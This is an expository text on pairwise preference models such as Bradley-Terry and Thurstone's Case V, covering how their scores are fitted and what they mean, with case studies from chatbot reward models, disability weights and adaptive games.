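The first two gaps should add up to the third, because each is a difference between two of the same three scores: (sA − sB) + (sB − sC) = sA − sC. The players who compared A with C did not know the other two results, so their answers are an independent check on whether one score per level is enough. Under Bradley-Terry, the sum is 1.99, which matches the observed gap between A and C. Under Case V, the sum is 1.73 and the observed gap is 1.66. A gap of 1.73 predicts 89 wins for A over C, only one more than A received, so these data cannot show which model is better.

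If A beats C only 55 times and the other counts stay the same, the log-odds for A and C fall to 0.20, but the other two gaps still add up to 1.99. No three scores can reproduce these counts, so the researcher needs a rule for choosing the scores that fit best.

### Maximum likelihood

The usual rule is *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the scores under which the observed choices would have been most probable. For any set of scores, the model gives a probability for each choice that somebody made. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the likelihood. Because the product is tiny, researchers work with its logarithm:

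log-likelihood = Σ wij × ln P(i over j)

where wij is the number of times item i beat item j, and the sum covers every pair in both directions. The terms for A and B in the example are 73 × ln P(A over B) + 27 × ln P(B over A).

Under Bradley-Terry, the log-likelihood is highest when every item's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. In the altered example, A won 128 of its 200 comparisons, B won 100 and C won 72. Scores of 0.39, 0 and −0.39 match these totals. With these scores, the model predicts that A beats B 60 times, B beats C 60 times and A beats C 68 times. The scores average zero, whereas the earlier ones put C at zero, but only the differences between scores matter.

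The model misses all three counts by about 13 wins, but this does not show in the scores, which look reasonable, with A on top and equal steps down to B and C. If the players had produced counts of 60, 60 and 68, each level's total wins would have been unchanged, and the fit would have returned the same scores. Bradley-Terry scores depend only on how often each pair met and on each item's total wins, so they cannot show whether the results for individual pairs contradict each other.

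To find out, the researcher must compare the predictions with the original counts. Chance would typically shift each count by about 5, so three predictions that each miss by 13 are too far off to ignore. A chi-squared test, which divides each squared miss by its expected variance and adds up the results, gives 23. Chance alone would give a value above 3.8 only one time in twenty. In the first version of the example, the result is practically zero.

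Changing the formula would not make the scores fit the altered example. Fang and colleagues explain that all the standard models based on score differences have a property called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two proportions. In the example, A would have to beat C at least 73 per cent of the time, but players chose A only 55 per cent of the time. This could happen because judges disagree about what fun is, or because a level does especially well against one particular rival.

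The number of checks on the model depends on the design. Comparing every pair of n items gives n(n − 1)/2 proportions, but there are only n − 1 independent score differences. With three items, there are three proportions and two independent differences, which leaves one check. Fang and colleagues list a dataset covering 53 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. Those 53 models form 1,378 possible pairs and have 52 independent differences, so the data could provide up to 1,326 checks.

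Cutting comparisons to save money can make the model impossible to test. *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (Burges, Shaked and colleagues, 2005) proves that if items are arranged in a sequence, any probabilities for the neighbouring pairs determine the probabilities for all the other pairs. A researcher who compares only A with B and B with C will therefore get a perfect fit whatever people answer. To test the model, she needs at least one comparison that closes a loop, such as A with C.

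### Finding the best scores

For three items a few guesses are enough to find the best scores, but larger sets need a systematic procedure. Zermelo's, which is still in use, gives every item a strength of 1 and then repeats one update:

new strength = old strength × actual wins ÷ wins predicted by the current strengths

In the altered example, equal strengths predict 100 wins for each level. A won 128, so its strength rises to 1.28, while B stays at 1.00 and C falls to 0.72. After another round the strengths are 1.36, 0.98 and 0.67. The gap between the scores of A and C goes from 0.58 to 0.72, 0.75 and 0.77, which is the final value to two decimal places. The log-likelihood has only one peak, so other starting values lead to the same scores.

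Convergence can be much slower with larger or sparser data. In *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, Newman (2022) rearranges the same equation so that an item's wins and losses appear separately, each weighted by the strength of the opponents. His version reaches the same scores, in some cases more than a hundred times faster. Fang and colleagues recommend updating the strengths one at a time, because updating them all together may fail to converge if the items fall into two groups and nearly all comparisons are between the groups, as when students answer test questions.

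Maximum likelihood also avoids a problem with converting each proportion into a gap and averaging the gaps. Thurstone pointed out that a proportion of 0.99 measures a gap less reliably than one of 0.55, and he proposed giving less weight to extreme proportions. In 100 comparisons, going from 99 wins to 100 raises the log-odds from 4.6 to infinity, while going from 55 to 56 raises them by 0.04. Maximum likelihood needs no separate weights because it works with the probability of each answer instead of converting individual proportions into gaps.

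### When there is no solution

Suppose A wins all 200 of its comparisons. A higher score would always make those wins more probable, so its best-fitting score is infinite. Likewise, if five racing games beat five puzzle games every time, the gap between the two groups' fitted scores will grow without limit, even if results within each group are mixed.

Finite scores exist only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. If C has beaten B once and B has beaten A once, those wins form a chain from C to A, even if C has never beaten A. If one group of items has won every comparison with the rest, no chain leads from the rest to that group, so the scores cannot all be finite. The chain condition is stricter than the one for placing all the items on a common scale, which requires only that comparisons connect them.

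One remedy is to start with a mild assumption about the scores, called a *prior*, and update it with the data. Newman assumes that before any comparisons, an item's chance of beating an average item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This has the same effect in the formula as giving every item one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average opponent. An item that wins all ten comparisons against average opponents then counts as having 11 wins and 1 loss, for a score of ln 11, or 2.4. The drawback is that the prior pulls all scores towards the middle, most strongly for items with few comparisons.

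### Scoring items nobody has compared

A separate score for each item has an obvious limitation: a new item has no score until people compare it. The designer who has tested three ghost speeds in Pac-Man knows nothing about a fourth. She can get around this by computing the score from the item's *features*, meaning its measurable properties. She might write

s = w1 × ghost speed + w2 × number of ghosts

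and fit the two weights instead of a score for each version. The likelihood stays the same, except that each score now comes from the formula. Once she has the weights, she can calculate a score for any combination of speed and number, whether or not anybody has played it. This particular formula can only rise or fall steadily with speed, so if players prefer medium speed she will need a more flexible one.

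Burges and colleagues used a neural network as the flexible formula in RankNet, a system built at Microsoft to order search results. The network takes the features of one document and produces one score. During training it scores two documents, and the logistic function turns the difference between their scores into a probability that the first should rank higher. Training then adjusts the network to make the correct order more probable. The pressure to widen the gap between the scores is proportional to the probability given to the wrong order, which is 0.4 if the correct order has a probability of 0.6, and 0.01 if it has a probability of 0.99. Pairs whose correct order already has a high probability therefore have little influence.

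RankNet's search data covered 17,004 queries, with up to 1,000 documents per query and 569 features per document. People had rated some of the documents from 1 to 5, and the researchers turned these ratings into ordered pairs of documents from the same query. They also tried artificial data, where they knew the true order and there were no human errors. When another neural network had generated that order, a small network trained on 12,500 items put 98 per cent of new pairs in the right order, compared with 90 per cent for a weighted sum of the features. When a random polynomial had generated it, both methods got 69 per cent right. Scoring unseen items works only if the features contain the relevant information and the formula can learn the pattern.

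Using features also changes which comparisons are necessary. Fang and colleagues list a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers with about 160,000 comparisons and 320,000 answers, so a typical answer appears just once. If each answer had a separate score, every winner's score would go to plus infinity and every loser's to minus infinity. Reward models for chatbots depend on a shared formula that computes scores from features, which avoids this problem because one comparison can provide information about the features of answers in all the others.

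### How many comparisons are enough

Scores can be imprecise even when the model fits well. The gap of 0.99 between A and B, estimated from 100 comparisons of that pair alone, has a standard error of about 0.23, so the true gap could easily be 0.6 or 1.4. Halving the standard error takes four times as many comparisons.

Researchers with many items to compare need to know how many pairs they can leave out. Fang and colleagues review the theory for pairs chosen at random, which looks for conditions under which even the least accurate score estimate approaches its true value as the number of items, n, grows. Simons and Yao proved in 1999 that this happens if people compare every pair. Later work lowered the required share of pairs to the order of (log n)³/n, and then to (log n)/n. For 1,000 items, ignoring constant factors, the first share is about a third of all pairs and the second is 0.7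 per cent, or about 3,500 of 499,500 pairs. The share cannot go much lower, because random selection would then probably leave at least one item with no comparisons.

The constant factors matter in practice, so these figures are only a rough guide. They correspond to an average of 5 partners per item for 100 items and 7 for 1,000, so the ten comparisons per essay that Kinnear and colleagues found sufficient seems about right. The theory also assumes that the choice of pairs does not depend on the items' quality, an assumption that adaptive selection deliberately breaks. Comparisons in real data are often unevenly distributed too. Tennis players from different eras, for example, are connected mainly through those whose careers overlapped. Fang and colleagues list a unified theory for such uneven patterns among the field's open problems.

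When the score is computed from features, the number of comparisons needed depends more on the number of features than on the number of items. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that the true score is a weighted sum of d known features. It shows that with n comparisons the error in the weights is at most of order √(d/n), apart from a term for the desired confidence level. Ten times as many features therefore require about ten times as many comparisons for the same error bound. However, the paper measures the error only in directions in which the compared items differed. If the two games in every pair had the same number of ghosts, the comparisons would not show whether adding a fifth ghost makes the game more fun, however many were collected.

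## What a fitted score measures

Adding 5 to every score doesn't change any predictions, so scores can reproduce thousands of choices without showing whether any item is good. If a designer fits scores to three levels of a game, the sign of a level's score doesn't show whether the level is enjoyable or dull.

To find out whether players enjoy any of the levels, the designer has to ask players a different question. She could add "doing nothing for five minutes" as a fourth item, let players compare it with each level, and set its score to zero. A positive score would then mean the model predicts that most players would prefer that level to doing nothing.

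### Where the unit comes from

Thurstone chose one specimen, set its score to zero, and used the spread of people's impressions of it as his unit. The Bradley-Terry model's unit also comes from inconsistency in the answers, although the model involves no such visible choice. Suppose players choose level A over level B 73 per cent of the time, which gives a gap of 0.99 between their scores. The designer then recruits players who concentrate harder, and they choose A 88 per cent of the time. The gap doubles to 1.99, although the levels have not changed.

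*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) includes the judge's ability, β, in the formula. The chance that a judge picks the better of two answers is the logistic function of β times the gap in quality between them. A judge with a β of zero is guessing, and one with a very high β is nearly always right. Only the product of β and the gap affects the choices, so no number of comparisons can distinguish a large gap seen by careless judges from a small one seen by careful judges. If the gaps in a set of pairs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and β is also 1, judges pick the better answer about 67 per cent of the time. Doubling either β or the standard deviation raises this to about 78 per cent.

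The inconsistency can also come from differences between people. In one derivation of the Bradley-Terry model, Sun and colleagues assume that each judge would always give the same answer to the same pair, and that the only chance is in which judge receives it. A gap of 1.99 then means that 12 per cent of people disagree with the majority. It doesn't measure how strongly anyone prefers one item to the other. If every judge agreed about every pair, all the gaps would be infinite and the scores would give only the order of the items.

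### Scores from different prompts

Developers usually ask people to compare two answers to the same *prompt*, the text a user gives to a chatbot. Suppose two poems written for one prompt have scores of 3 and 1, and two answers to a tax question have scores of 7 and 5. Subtracting 6 from both tax answers' scores leaves every prediction about these pairs unchanged, but the first poem now has the highest score of the four. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, states the general result that a different constant can be added for each prompt without affecting any predicted preference. It recommends evaluating a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and its effects in use, and warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility.

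A neural network scores every answer with the same formula, so it will give numbers to a poem and a tax answer even if judges never compared the two. The difference between a score of 3 and a score of 7 then depends on how the network happened to generalise. The same problem arises between people. If Anna's and Ben's comparisons produce separate sets of scores, we can't conclude from a 4 in hers and a 2 in his that she enjoyed her game more than he enjoyed his.

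Comparing answers to different prompts would connect their scores. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to avoid such comparisons and argue that they would improve the data. Under their assumptions, which include a symmetric, single-peaked distribution of scores for each prompt, two answers to different prompts differ more in score on average than two answers to the same prompt, so judges pick the better answer more often. The proof also assumes that judges are equally good at both kinds of comparison. This is doubtful, because "better" has a much less clear meaning when judges compare a poem with an answer about taxes than when they compare two poems.

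### Order and distance

The choice model affects the distance between two items more than their order. When fitted to a single pair, the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models both place A above B if A wins more than half the time. But they give different distances, especially when the distances are large. Suppose one pair of levels splits players 73 to 27 and another splits them 99 to 1. The second gap is 4.6 times the first under Bradley-Terry but only 3.8 times under Thurstone's Case V.

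More data could settle this in principle. If each of five levels in a row beats the next 73 per cent of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that the first will beat the last 98.2 per cent of the time, and Case V predicts 99.3 per cent. The designer would need several hundred comparisons of that one pair to tell the predictions apart. She can find equal distances more easily, because both models turn equal proportions into equal gaps. If players choose A over B as often as they choose B over C, B lies halfway between A and C under either model.

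Sun and colleagues argue that training a language model only requires rewards that put answers in the correct order. Any transformation that preserves this order, such as squaring positive scores, leaves the same answer ranked highest. They propose replacing the Bradley-Terry model with an ordinary classifier that takes one answer at a time and predicts whether it won or lost its comparison. The predicted log-odds of winning serve as the reward. They tested both approaches in more than 12,000 runs with six language models, and present the classifier as a workable and more flexible alternative.

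The argument holds if a program generates ten answers and shows the user the one with the highest score, or if a policy can learn to give its best answer every time. But reinforcement learning maximises average reward, and averages depend on the distances between scores. Suppose one way of playing a game always scores 1, while a riskier way scores 0 or 3 with equal probability. The risky way has the higher average, 1.5. If we replace every score with its square root, the order of the three outcomes stays the same, but the risky way now averages 0.87 and the safe way still averages 1. A system would therefore learn to take the risk if trained on the original scores, but to avoid it if trained on their square roots.

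Distances also matter when a program weighs the score against something else. Chatbot developers, for example, usually subtract a penalty for moving far from the original model. If more careful judges double all the gaps between scores, a penalty of the same size has only half as much influence. The developer may not notice, because the better answers are still the same ones. A shift, such as adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt, raises the average for all policies equally, so it does not affect which policy is best. It would matter if the developer showed only answers with a score above zero.

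### Is the attribute a quantity?

Thurstone called his scale "at best an artificial construct" and admitted that he had no idea what its physical reality might be, if it had any. His paper *Attitudes Can Be Measured* still met "a storm of criticism and controversy", as he put it in a memoir quoted in *L.L. Thurstone and Controversy* (Fisher, 2011). According to Thurstone, his critics assumed that attitudes were unmeasurable by definition. In *The Measurement of Value*, he gives a milder account, in which some colleagues criticised the paper and others defended it.

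An objection that rests on a definition cannot be tested. Thurstone answered a related complaint, that social phenomena are too complex for the methods of the older sciences. He thought this was probably false, because science looks for regularities and no regularity describes everything about a situation. He had found one in his own study of nationalities, where the order of the groups held across five wordings of the question.

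The psychologist Joel Michell raises a more serious objection. He argues that whether an attribute is a quantity is an empirical question, which researchers tend to skip. Military ranks, for example, have an order, but there is no amount of rank by which a captain exceeds a lieutenant. Enjoyment might be like that. A choice model's formula would produce distances anyway, and a good fit shows only that the formula describes people's choices. Michell also points out that the Rasch model, a close relative of Bradley-Terry used for test answers, gets its distances from error. If people stopped making errors, the information about distance would disappear, whereas we would normally expect a measurement to improve as errors become rarer.

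One reply is that the distances have to pass a test. In the earlier example with three levels, the gaps between neighbouring levels had to add up to the gap between the first and the last. They did in one set of data and failed badly in another, so the formula does not guarantee success. But this tests the scores and the assumed noise together, so either could cause a failure. Thurstone believed that only one shape of noise could give consistent results. He thought experimental data easily ruled out a rectangular distribution, and suggested checking whether the normal distribution fits better than triangular and other shapes. He wrote that showing this might be the most fundamental discovery yet made in psychological measurement. He had not shown it, and used the normal distribution because the resulting scores agreed closely with the data.

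*Conjoint measurement*, a theory that Luce and the statistician John Tukey published in 1964, offers a way to test for distances without assuming a particular curve. It uses only the order of the observed proportions. Suppose players choose A over B 75 per cent of the time and C over D 60 per cent of the time. If choices depend on score differences, the gap from A to B must be larger than the gap from C to D. Simple algebra then shows that the gap from A to C must be larger than the gap from B to D:

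if sA − sB > sC − sD, then sA − sC > sB − sD

Players should therefore choose A over C more often than B over D. If they choose A over C 65 per cent of the time and B over D 80 per cent of the time, no set of scores can fit the results using a normal curve, a logistic curve or any other rising curve that is the same for all pairs.

Michell himself has recommended tests of this kind, but they only partly address his objection. Observed proportions vary by chance, so a researcher needs many judgements to know whether a violation is real. If the data pass the tests, she has shown that the proportions behave like differences between quantities. She must still infer that there is a quantity of enjoyment in the players' minds.

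If the scores predict players' choices well, the designer can use them to choose a version of her game without knowing whether fun is a quantity. The same is true of any decision that depends only on which item people will choose. Good predictions don't justify multiplying a score by a number of people or adding it to something else, because those operations require a true zero.

### Disability weights

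The Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that compares the health lost to different illnesses and injuries, depends on such operations. It measures this loss in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). A year of life lost to early death counts as 1 DALY, and a year lived with an illness counts as a fraction called the *disability weight*, where 0 means full health and 1 means a loss equivalent to death. If 1,000 people live for a year with an illness weighted 0.2, the loss is 200 DALYs, the same as if 200 people had each died a year early.

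For the 1996 edition, a small group of health professionals set the weights. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* describes their main method, which compared the value of extending healthy people's lives with that of extending the lives of people with a particular condition. In *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012) instead asked the general public an easier question, which was to say which of two imaginary people, described in everyday language, was healthier.

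Interviewers put these questions to 13,902 adults in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States. Another 16,328 people, from 167 countries, took part online. Together they gave 379,492 answers about 220 states of health. The scores come from probit regression, which is equivalent to Thurstone's Case V.

These scores had no zero and no connection with death, so some of the online participants also answered a second kind of question. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues, 2015), which repeated the survey in Europe, gives the wording. Participants chose which of two health programmes had the greater benefit. One saved 1,000 people from an illness that causes rapid death. The other saved a larger number, between 1,500 and 10,000, from an illness that is not fatal but lasts for life. If participants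 split evenly when the second programme helped 5,000 people, then 5,000 cases of the non-fatal illness are as bad as 1,000 deaths, and its weight is 1,000 ÷ 5,000, or 0.2.

Salomon and colleagues asked this question about only 30 states. They used the answers to estimate weights for those states, converted each weight w to its log-odds, ln(w ÷ (1 − w)), and fitted a straight line relating the log-odds to the comparison scores. They then used the line to calculate weights for all 220 states. Its intercept supplied the missing zero and its slope supplied the unit.

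The conversion keeps every weight between 0 and 1, but it turns equal steps on the comparison scale into unequal changes in weight. Moving from −4 to −3 in log-odds raises a weight from 0.018 to 0.047, while moving from −1 to 0 raises it from 0.27 to 0.50. The researchers could not have used the comparisons to determine which conversion to use. They chose log-odds because earlier evidence suggested that disability weights follow a normal distribution on that scale.

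The weights ranged from 0.003 for the long-term effects of treated fractures to 0.76 for acute schizophrenia. More than a quarter were below 0.05, so one year of life lost counts the same as more than 20 years in that health state. Weights this low depend heavily on the model. If the European numbers are a guide, an equal split even at 10,000 people corresponds to a weight of 0.1, so no question used a number large enough to split people equally on an illness weighted 0.05.

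Scores from each survey correlated at 0.9 or higher with the scores from all the data, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. Salomon and colleagues took this as strong evidence that people in different cultures share values about health. It is good evidence that they agree on the order and relative spacing of the states. But adding a constant to one set of scores, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change a correlation, so it cannot show that people agree on the zero or the unit. The household surveys did not include the second question, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot say whether people in different countries weigh illness against death in the same way.

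A later test of duration has the same limitation. Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015), in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, found a correlation of 0.98 between scores for health states described as lasting a week and scores for the same states described as lasting a lifetime. They concluded that the relative severity of health states may not depend on how long they last. But the two people in each comparison always had their conditions for the same length of time. If lasting a lifetime made every condition worse per year by the same amount, the comparisons would not have revealed it.

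The second question failed when Haagsma and colleagues put it to members of the public in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. Raising the number of people helped from 1,500 to 10,000 should have made the second programme far more attractive, but on average the share choosing it rose by only 12 percentage points among the least educated participants and 19 among the most educated. Many people may have answered at random. The original online volunteers, by contrast, had sought out the survey, and 93 per cent of them had a higher education.

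Haagsma and colleagues therefore converted their scores using the 2010 weights. The 2013 revision of the global study pooled both sets of comparisons, from nearly 61,000 people, and reused the 2010 answers to the second question. Doubling the number of participants thus improved the estimates of the distances between states but provided no new information about where zero lies. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* borrowed the 2013 weights and acknowledges that its results do not reflect how Dutch people weigh illness against death.

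Critics have questioned what participants understood by "healthier". People may not think of a blind or infertile person as ill, and the public gave both conditions much lower weights than the professionals did. Salomon and colleagues say that the lower weight for blindness may partly reflect their decision to measure loss of health but not loss of wellbeing. Critics also say that the study overstates international agreement, and that nobody has validated the conversion of comparisons into weights that can be multiplied and added. Of these two objections, the lack of validation is more damaging, because the calculated burden of every non-fatal illness depends on that conversion.

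The weights also depend on the descriptions. In 2010, the description of complete hearing loss left out difficulty communicating and relating to other people, and that of spinal cord injury left out incontinence. Adding these details in the 2013 revision raised both weights sixfold.

| Condition | Earlier weight | Later weight | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness | 0.60 | 0.20 | Public comparisons replaced professional judgements |
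| Infertility | 0.18 | 0.01 | Public comparisons replaced professional judgements |
| Complete hearing loss | 0.033 | 0.215 | Description mentioned social difficulties |
| Spinal cord injury below the neck, treated | 0.047 | 0.296 | Description mentioned incontinence |

The choice of second question can matter just as much. *Establishing disability weights for congenital pediatric surgical conditions* reports a study in which 78 people in Kenya compared conditions present at birth. The researchers converted the comparisons into weights in two ways, once with values from the global study and once with the participants' own answers to a *time trade-off*, which asks how many years of life someone would give up to be healthy. The two methods gave nearly the same weight for hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain (0.587 and 0.607), but very different weights for a cleft lip (0.076 and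 0.293). A health ministry planning for 1,000 children with untreated cleft lips would therefore count either 76 or 293 DALYs a year from the same comparisons.

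## Steering a game by a model of enjoyment

A program that adjusts a game can use a score with no true zero and an arbitrary unit, because it only has to identify which change will raise the score. Yannakakis and Hallam built such a program for Bug-Smasher, the floor-tile game they also used to compare ratings with choices. They then asked children whether the adjusted game was more fun. Few studies follow the method from the first comparison to a test of the result.

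### Fitting the model

Bug-Smasher runs on a square of 36 tiles. Coloured lights, the "bugs", appear on one tile after another, and the child tries to step on each before it goes out. The researchers could set how fast the bugs appeared and disappeared, and how widely they spread over the floor. They measured the spread by entropy, which is low if the bugs appear on only a few tiles and high if any tile could be next. Speed stood for challenge and spread for curiosity. Three levels of each gave nine versions of the game.

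In Yannakakis and Hallam's *Game and Player Feature Selection for Entertainment Capture*, 72 children aged 8 to 10 each played two of these versions for 90 seconds, in both orders, and said after each pair which game was more fun. Equipment failures spoiled 7 of the 144 pairs, leaving 137. The tiles also recorded how each child played, and the researchers reduced these recordings to nine numbers, including the child's average response time, number of steps and variation in foot pressure.

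Neither setting had a clear relation to fun. Children preferred the faster game exactly as often as the slower one, and the wider spread only slightly more often than the narrower one, a difference that could easily be chance. Reaction speed was more informative. In 84 of the 137 pairs (61 per cent), the child preferred the game in which they had reacted faster.

The researchers then used an evolutionary algorithm to fit a neural network with 20 internal units, which took several measurements from one game and produced a score between 0 and 1. The algorithm started with 1,000 networks with random weights, favoured those whose scores agreed best with the children's choices, and combined and altered them over as many as 10,000 generations. Yannakakis and Hallam (2007), in *Feature Selection for Capturing the Experience of Fun*, explain that the standard way of training a network needs a target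 output for every example, and nobody could supply a target score for a game. Evolution was not the only option, however, because RankNet had avoided this problem two years earlier by training on the difference between two scores.

The researchers started with response time as the only input, which predicted 62 per cent of the comparisons held out from fitting. They then added inputs one at a time, choosing whichever measurement improved accuracy most. Adding the variation in foot pressure, the spread of the bugs and the number of steps raised accuracy to 77.77 per cent, and a fifth input lowered it. The 77.77 per cent is an average for three networks, each fitted to two thirds of the data and tested on the remaining third. It is probably a little too high, because the researchers used the same held-out comparisons to choose the inputs.

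The three networks scored 70, 73 and 90 per cent, and the researchers used the best one to control the game. Since all three had the same design, its lead may be due to being tested on an easier third of the data. This network generally predicted more fun from a medium or wide spread for children who reacted quickly, and from a narrow spread for those who reacted slowly. If that is right, spread had little overall relation to fun because quick and slow children enjoyed different spreads.

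### Adjusting the game during play

The children had judged whole games, but the controller needed a score while the game was still running. Yannakakis and Hallam assumed that a child's judgement applied equally to every part of the game, which they admit is "rather dubious". They then tested how well the three networks could predict the same choices from shorter stretches of play. Accuracy fell to 62 per cent with 45 seconds of play and settled around 58 per cent with less. Below 30 seconds, some stretches contained too few steps to calculate the inputs. Accuracy was highest with 45-second stretches that started every 15 seconds, at 65 per cent compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Even that figure may be too high, because the test included comparisons that the researchers had used to fit the networks.

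The controller could therefore act three times in each game, after 45, 60 and 75 seconds. Each time, it calculated how the score would change if the bugs spread out slightly more and the child kept playing in the same way. This is the partial derivative of the score y with respect to the spread H:

∂y/∂H = y(1 − y) × Σ oᵢ(1 − oᵢ)aᵢbᵢ

Here oᵢ is the output of internal unit i, aᵢ is the weight from the spread to that unit, and bᵢ is the weight from that unit to the score. If the derivative was above 0.1, the controller raised the spread by one level. If it was below −0.1, the controller lowered the spread by one level. Between those values, the controller raised or lowered the spread at random. Repeatedly changing a setting in the direction that raises a score is called *gradient ascent*.

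Speed was not an input to the network, so the network's score had no derivative with respect to speed. But speed strongly affected two inputs, response time and the number of steps, so the researchers wrote a rule by hand. The controller sped the game up if the score would rise with more steps and faster responses, slowed it down if the score would rise with fewer steps and slower responses, and otherwise left the speed unchanged.

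The derivative gives the direction of improvement for a very small change, but the controller had to move a full level on a three-level scale. If the best spread lay just above the current one, a full step could overshoot it and lower the score. The derivative also contains the factor y(1 − y), which falls from 0.25 at a score of 0.5 to about 0.05 at a score of 0.05. A very low score therefore tends to make the derivative small, so the controller is more likely to choose at random in a game that badly needs correcting.

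The derivative also ignores the child's response to the change. When the bugs spread out, the child has further to run and may react more slowly, which changes the score again. The full effect of a setting s is

dy/ds = ∂y/∂s + Σ (∂y/∂pⱼ × dpⱼ/ds)

where each pⱼ is a measurement of how the child plays. Suppose that a wider spread raises the score directly at a rate of 0.3. If it also raises response time at a rate of 0.5, and the score falls by 0.8 for each unit of response time, the full effect is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. The controller would widen the spread, and the score would fall. For spread, the controller used only the direct term. For speed, it relied on the researchers' assumption about the signs of the others.

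### The test on new children

The researchers tested the controller on 24 children who had never seen the game. Each child played two adaptive games and two static ones, which stayed at medium speed and spread. After each game except the first, the child compared it with the previous one in the four-alternative format. Fifty of these comparisons paired an adaptive game with a static one.

The children preferred the adaptive game in 18 comparisons and the static one in 12. In the other 20, they found both equally fun, and no child answered that neither was fun. Yannakakis and Hallam acknowledge that 18 out of 30 is not statistically significant, but they give its probability under random choice as 0.10, which is the probability of 19 or more. The exact one-sided probability of 18 or more is 0.18. The comparisons were also not independent, since each child made several.

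They also report that 76 per cent of the answers rated the adaptive game as better than or equal to the static game, with a probability of 0.00016. This figure counts all 20 ties in favour of the adaptive game. The static game gets 64 per cent if the ties are counted in its favour instead. If the other 30 answers had been split evenly, both games would have got 70 per cent by this method, so 76 per cent is unremarkable.

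The model's own score improved much more clearly. It differed by at least 0.05 between the static and adaptive games in 37 of the 50 pairs, and the adaptive game scored higher in 28 of those. If increases and decreases were equally likely, 28 or more increases out of 37 would occur about once in 800 tries. The score tended to rise whichever game the child preferred. The controller adjusted the game to raise the score, which could increase fun only to the extent that a higher score still corresponded to more fun.

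Even the rise in the score was not entirely due to the controller. For one boy who preferred the adaptive game, the score was 0.06 in the static game and 0.73 in the adaptive one. The spread increased from 0.50 to 0.68, but the variation in his foot pressure was also 13 times as high. The controller could not set his foot pressure, and it is unclear from the two games whether the wider spread caused the change.

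The best evidence for the model comes from the controller's mistakes. The score was appreciably lower 15 seconds after 28 of its 150 adjustments, and nearly all of these cases involved the spread. At least one such drop occurred in 10 of the 12 games that children liked less than the static version, but in only 6 of the 18 that they liked more. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, so the score tracked something about the children's preferences. However, a child who was losing interest for some other reason might also have stepped less often and reacted more slowly, which could have lowered the score even if the adjustment was good.

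The static game also never changed, so some children may have preferred the adaptive one for its variety. A third version, with random changes at 45, 60 and 75 seconds, would have separated the effect of variety from the effect of the model. Yannakakis and Hallam found that the controller's occasional random choices of spread had no significant effect on preferences, but they did not compare the adaptive game with one that changed only at random.

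They suggest replacing their hand-written rules with reinforcement learning that uses the change in the model's score as its reward, much as developers later trained chatbots on reward models. The program could then learn how players respond to each setting, which the derivative leaves out. But it would still be learning to raise the model's score, so it would inherit any errors in the model.

### Predicting fun without being able to change it

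In *Modeling Player Experience in Super Mario Bros*, Pedersen, Togelius and Yannakakis studied a public-domain clone of Nintendo's game, in which the player runs and jumps through a level with gaps and enemies. They varied the number of gaps, their average width, how evenly they were distributed, and whether the level reversed direction. Two values for each setting gave 16 versions. The researchers recruited players through blogs and mailing lists and analysed the first 120, each of whom compared two versions in both orders, for a total of 240 pairs.

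The players answered in the same four-alternative format, so the number of clear preferences varied. The researchers predicted these preferences with a single artificial neuron, a weighted sum passed through the logistic function. They chose it over a larger network because people can interpret its weights.

| Reported quality | Pairs with a clear preference | Accuracy of the best model | Settings with a significant linear correlation |
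|---|---|---|---|
| Fun | 161 | 69% | None |
| Challenge | 189 | 78% | Number, width and distribution of gaps |
| Frustration | 151 | 89% | Number, width and distribution of gaps |

A designer could use these results to make a level more challenging, for example by widening the gaps, but the results don't show how to make it more fun. The measurements that correlated with fun all described what players did, such as kicking turtle shells, hitting blocks that contained coins, killing enemies and running. Pedersen and colleagues concluded that they could not reliably predict fun from the features they controlled.

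Pedersen and colleagues' best model of fun included one setting, the proportion of the level that players had to cover from right to left. Its other inputs were the time players spent moving left and the share of enemies they killed by jumping on them. Pedersen and colleagues explain that they included the setting to correct the time spent moving left, which depends on the direction of the level. The setting's weight was negative, so gradient ascent would reduce the right-to-left proportion, but this would also change the time spent moving left that the weight was meant to correct.

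A score can therefore predict enjoyment well and still be useless for increasing it, if its inputs are consequences of play. A player who kicks many shells may be having fun because of the shells, or she may be kicking them because she is relaxed and doing well, in which case adding more turtles could achieve nothing. Evidence about the settings is stronger, because the researchers decided who played which version but did not control how many shells anyone kicked. If players had consistently preferred levels with wider gaps, the gaps would have been a likely cause.

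Bug-Smasher's speed rule has this problem. Children tended to take more steps in the games they preferred, and the controller sped the game up when the network predicted that more steps would raise the score. In the original comparisons, though, children had not preferred faster games to slower ones. A faster game may make a child take more steps without being more fun. The rule could still have helped if it picked out the children who liked speed, but the researchers did not test it separately from the spread rule.

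### Building levels to raise the predicted score

In *Towards Automatic Personalized Content Generation for Platform Games* (2010), the Mario researchers Shaker, Yannakakis and Togelius tried to solve the problem by always including all four settings in the model's inputs. They fitted larger networks to data from 327 players, and the network for fun was right about 70 per cent of the time. After each level, a program used the player's recorded behaviour to predict fun for each of about 12,000 possible combinations of settings, then built the next level from the combination with the highest prediction.

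This search covers large changes as well as small ones, so it avoids gradient ascent's overshooting problem. It still relies on the player behaving in the next level as in the last one. And because the settings are inputs to the network, some combination will always score highest, whether or not the settings have any real effect on fun.

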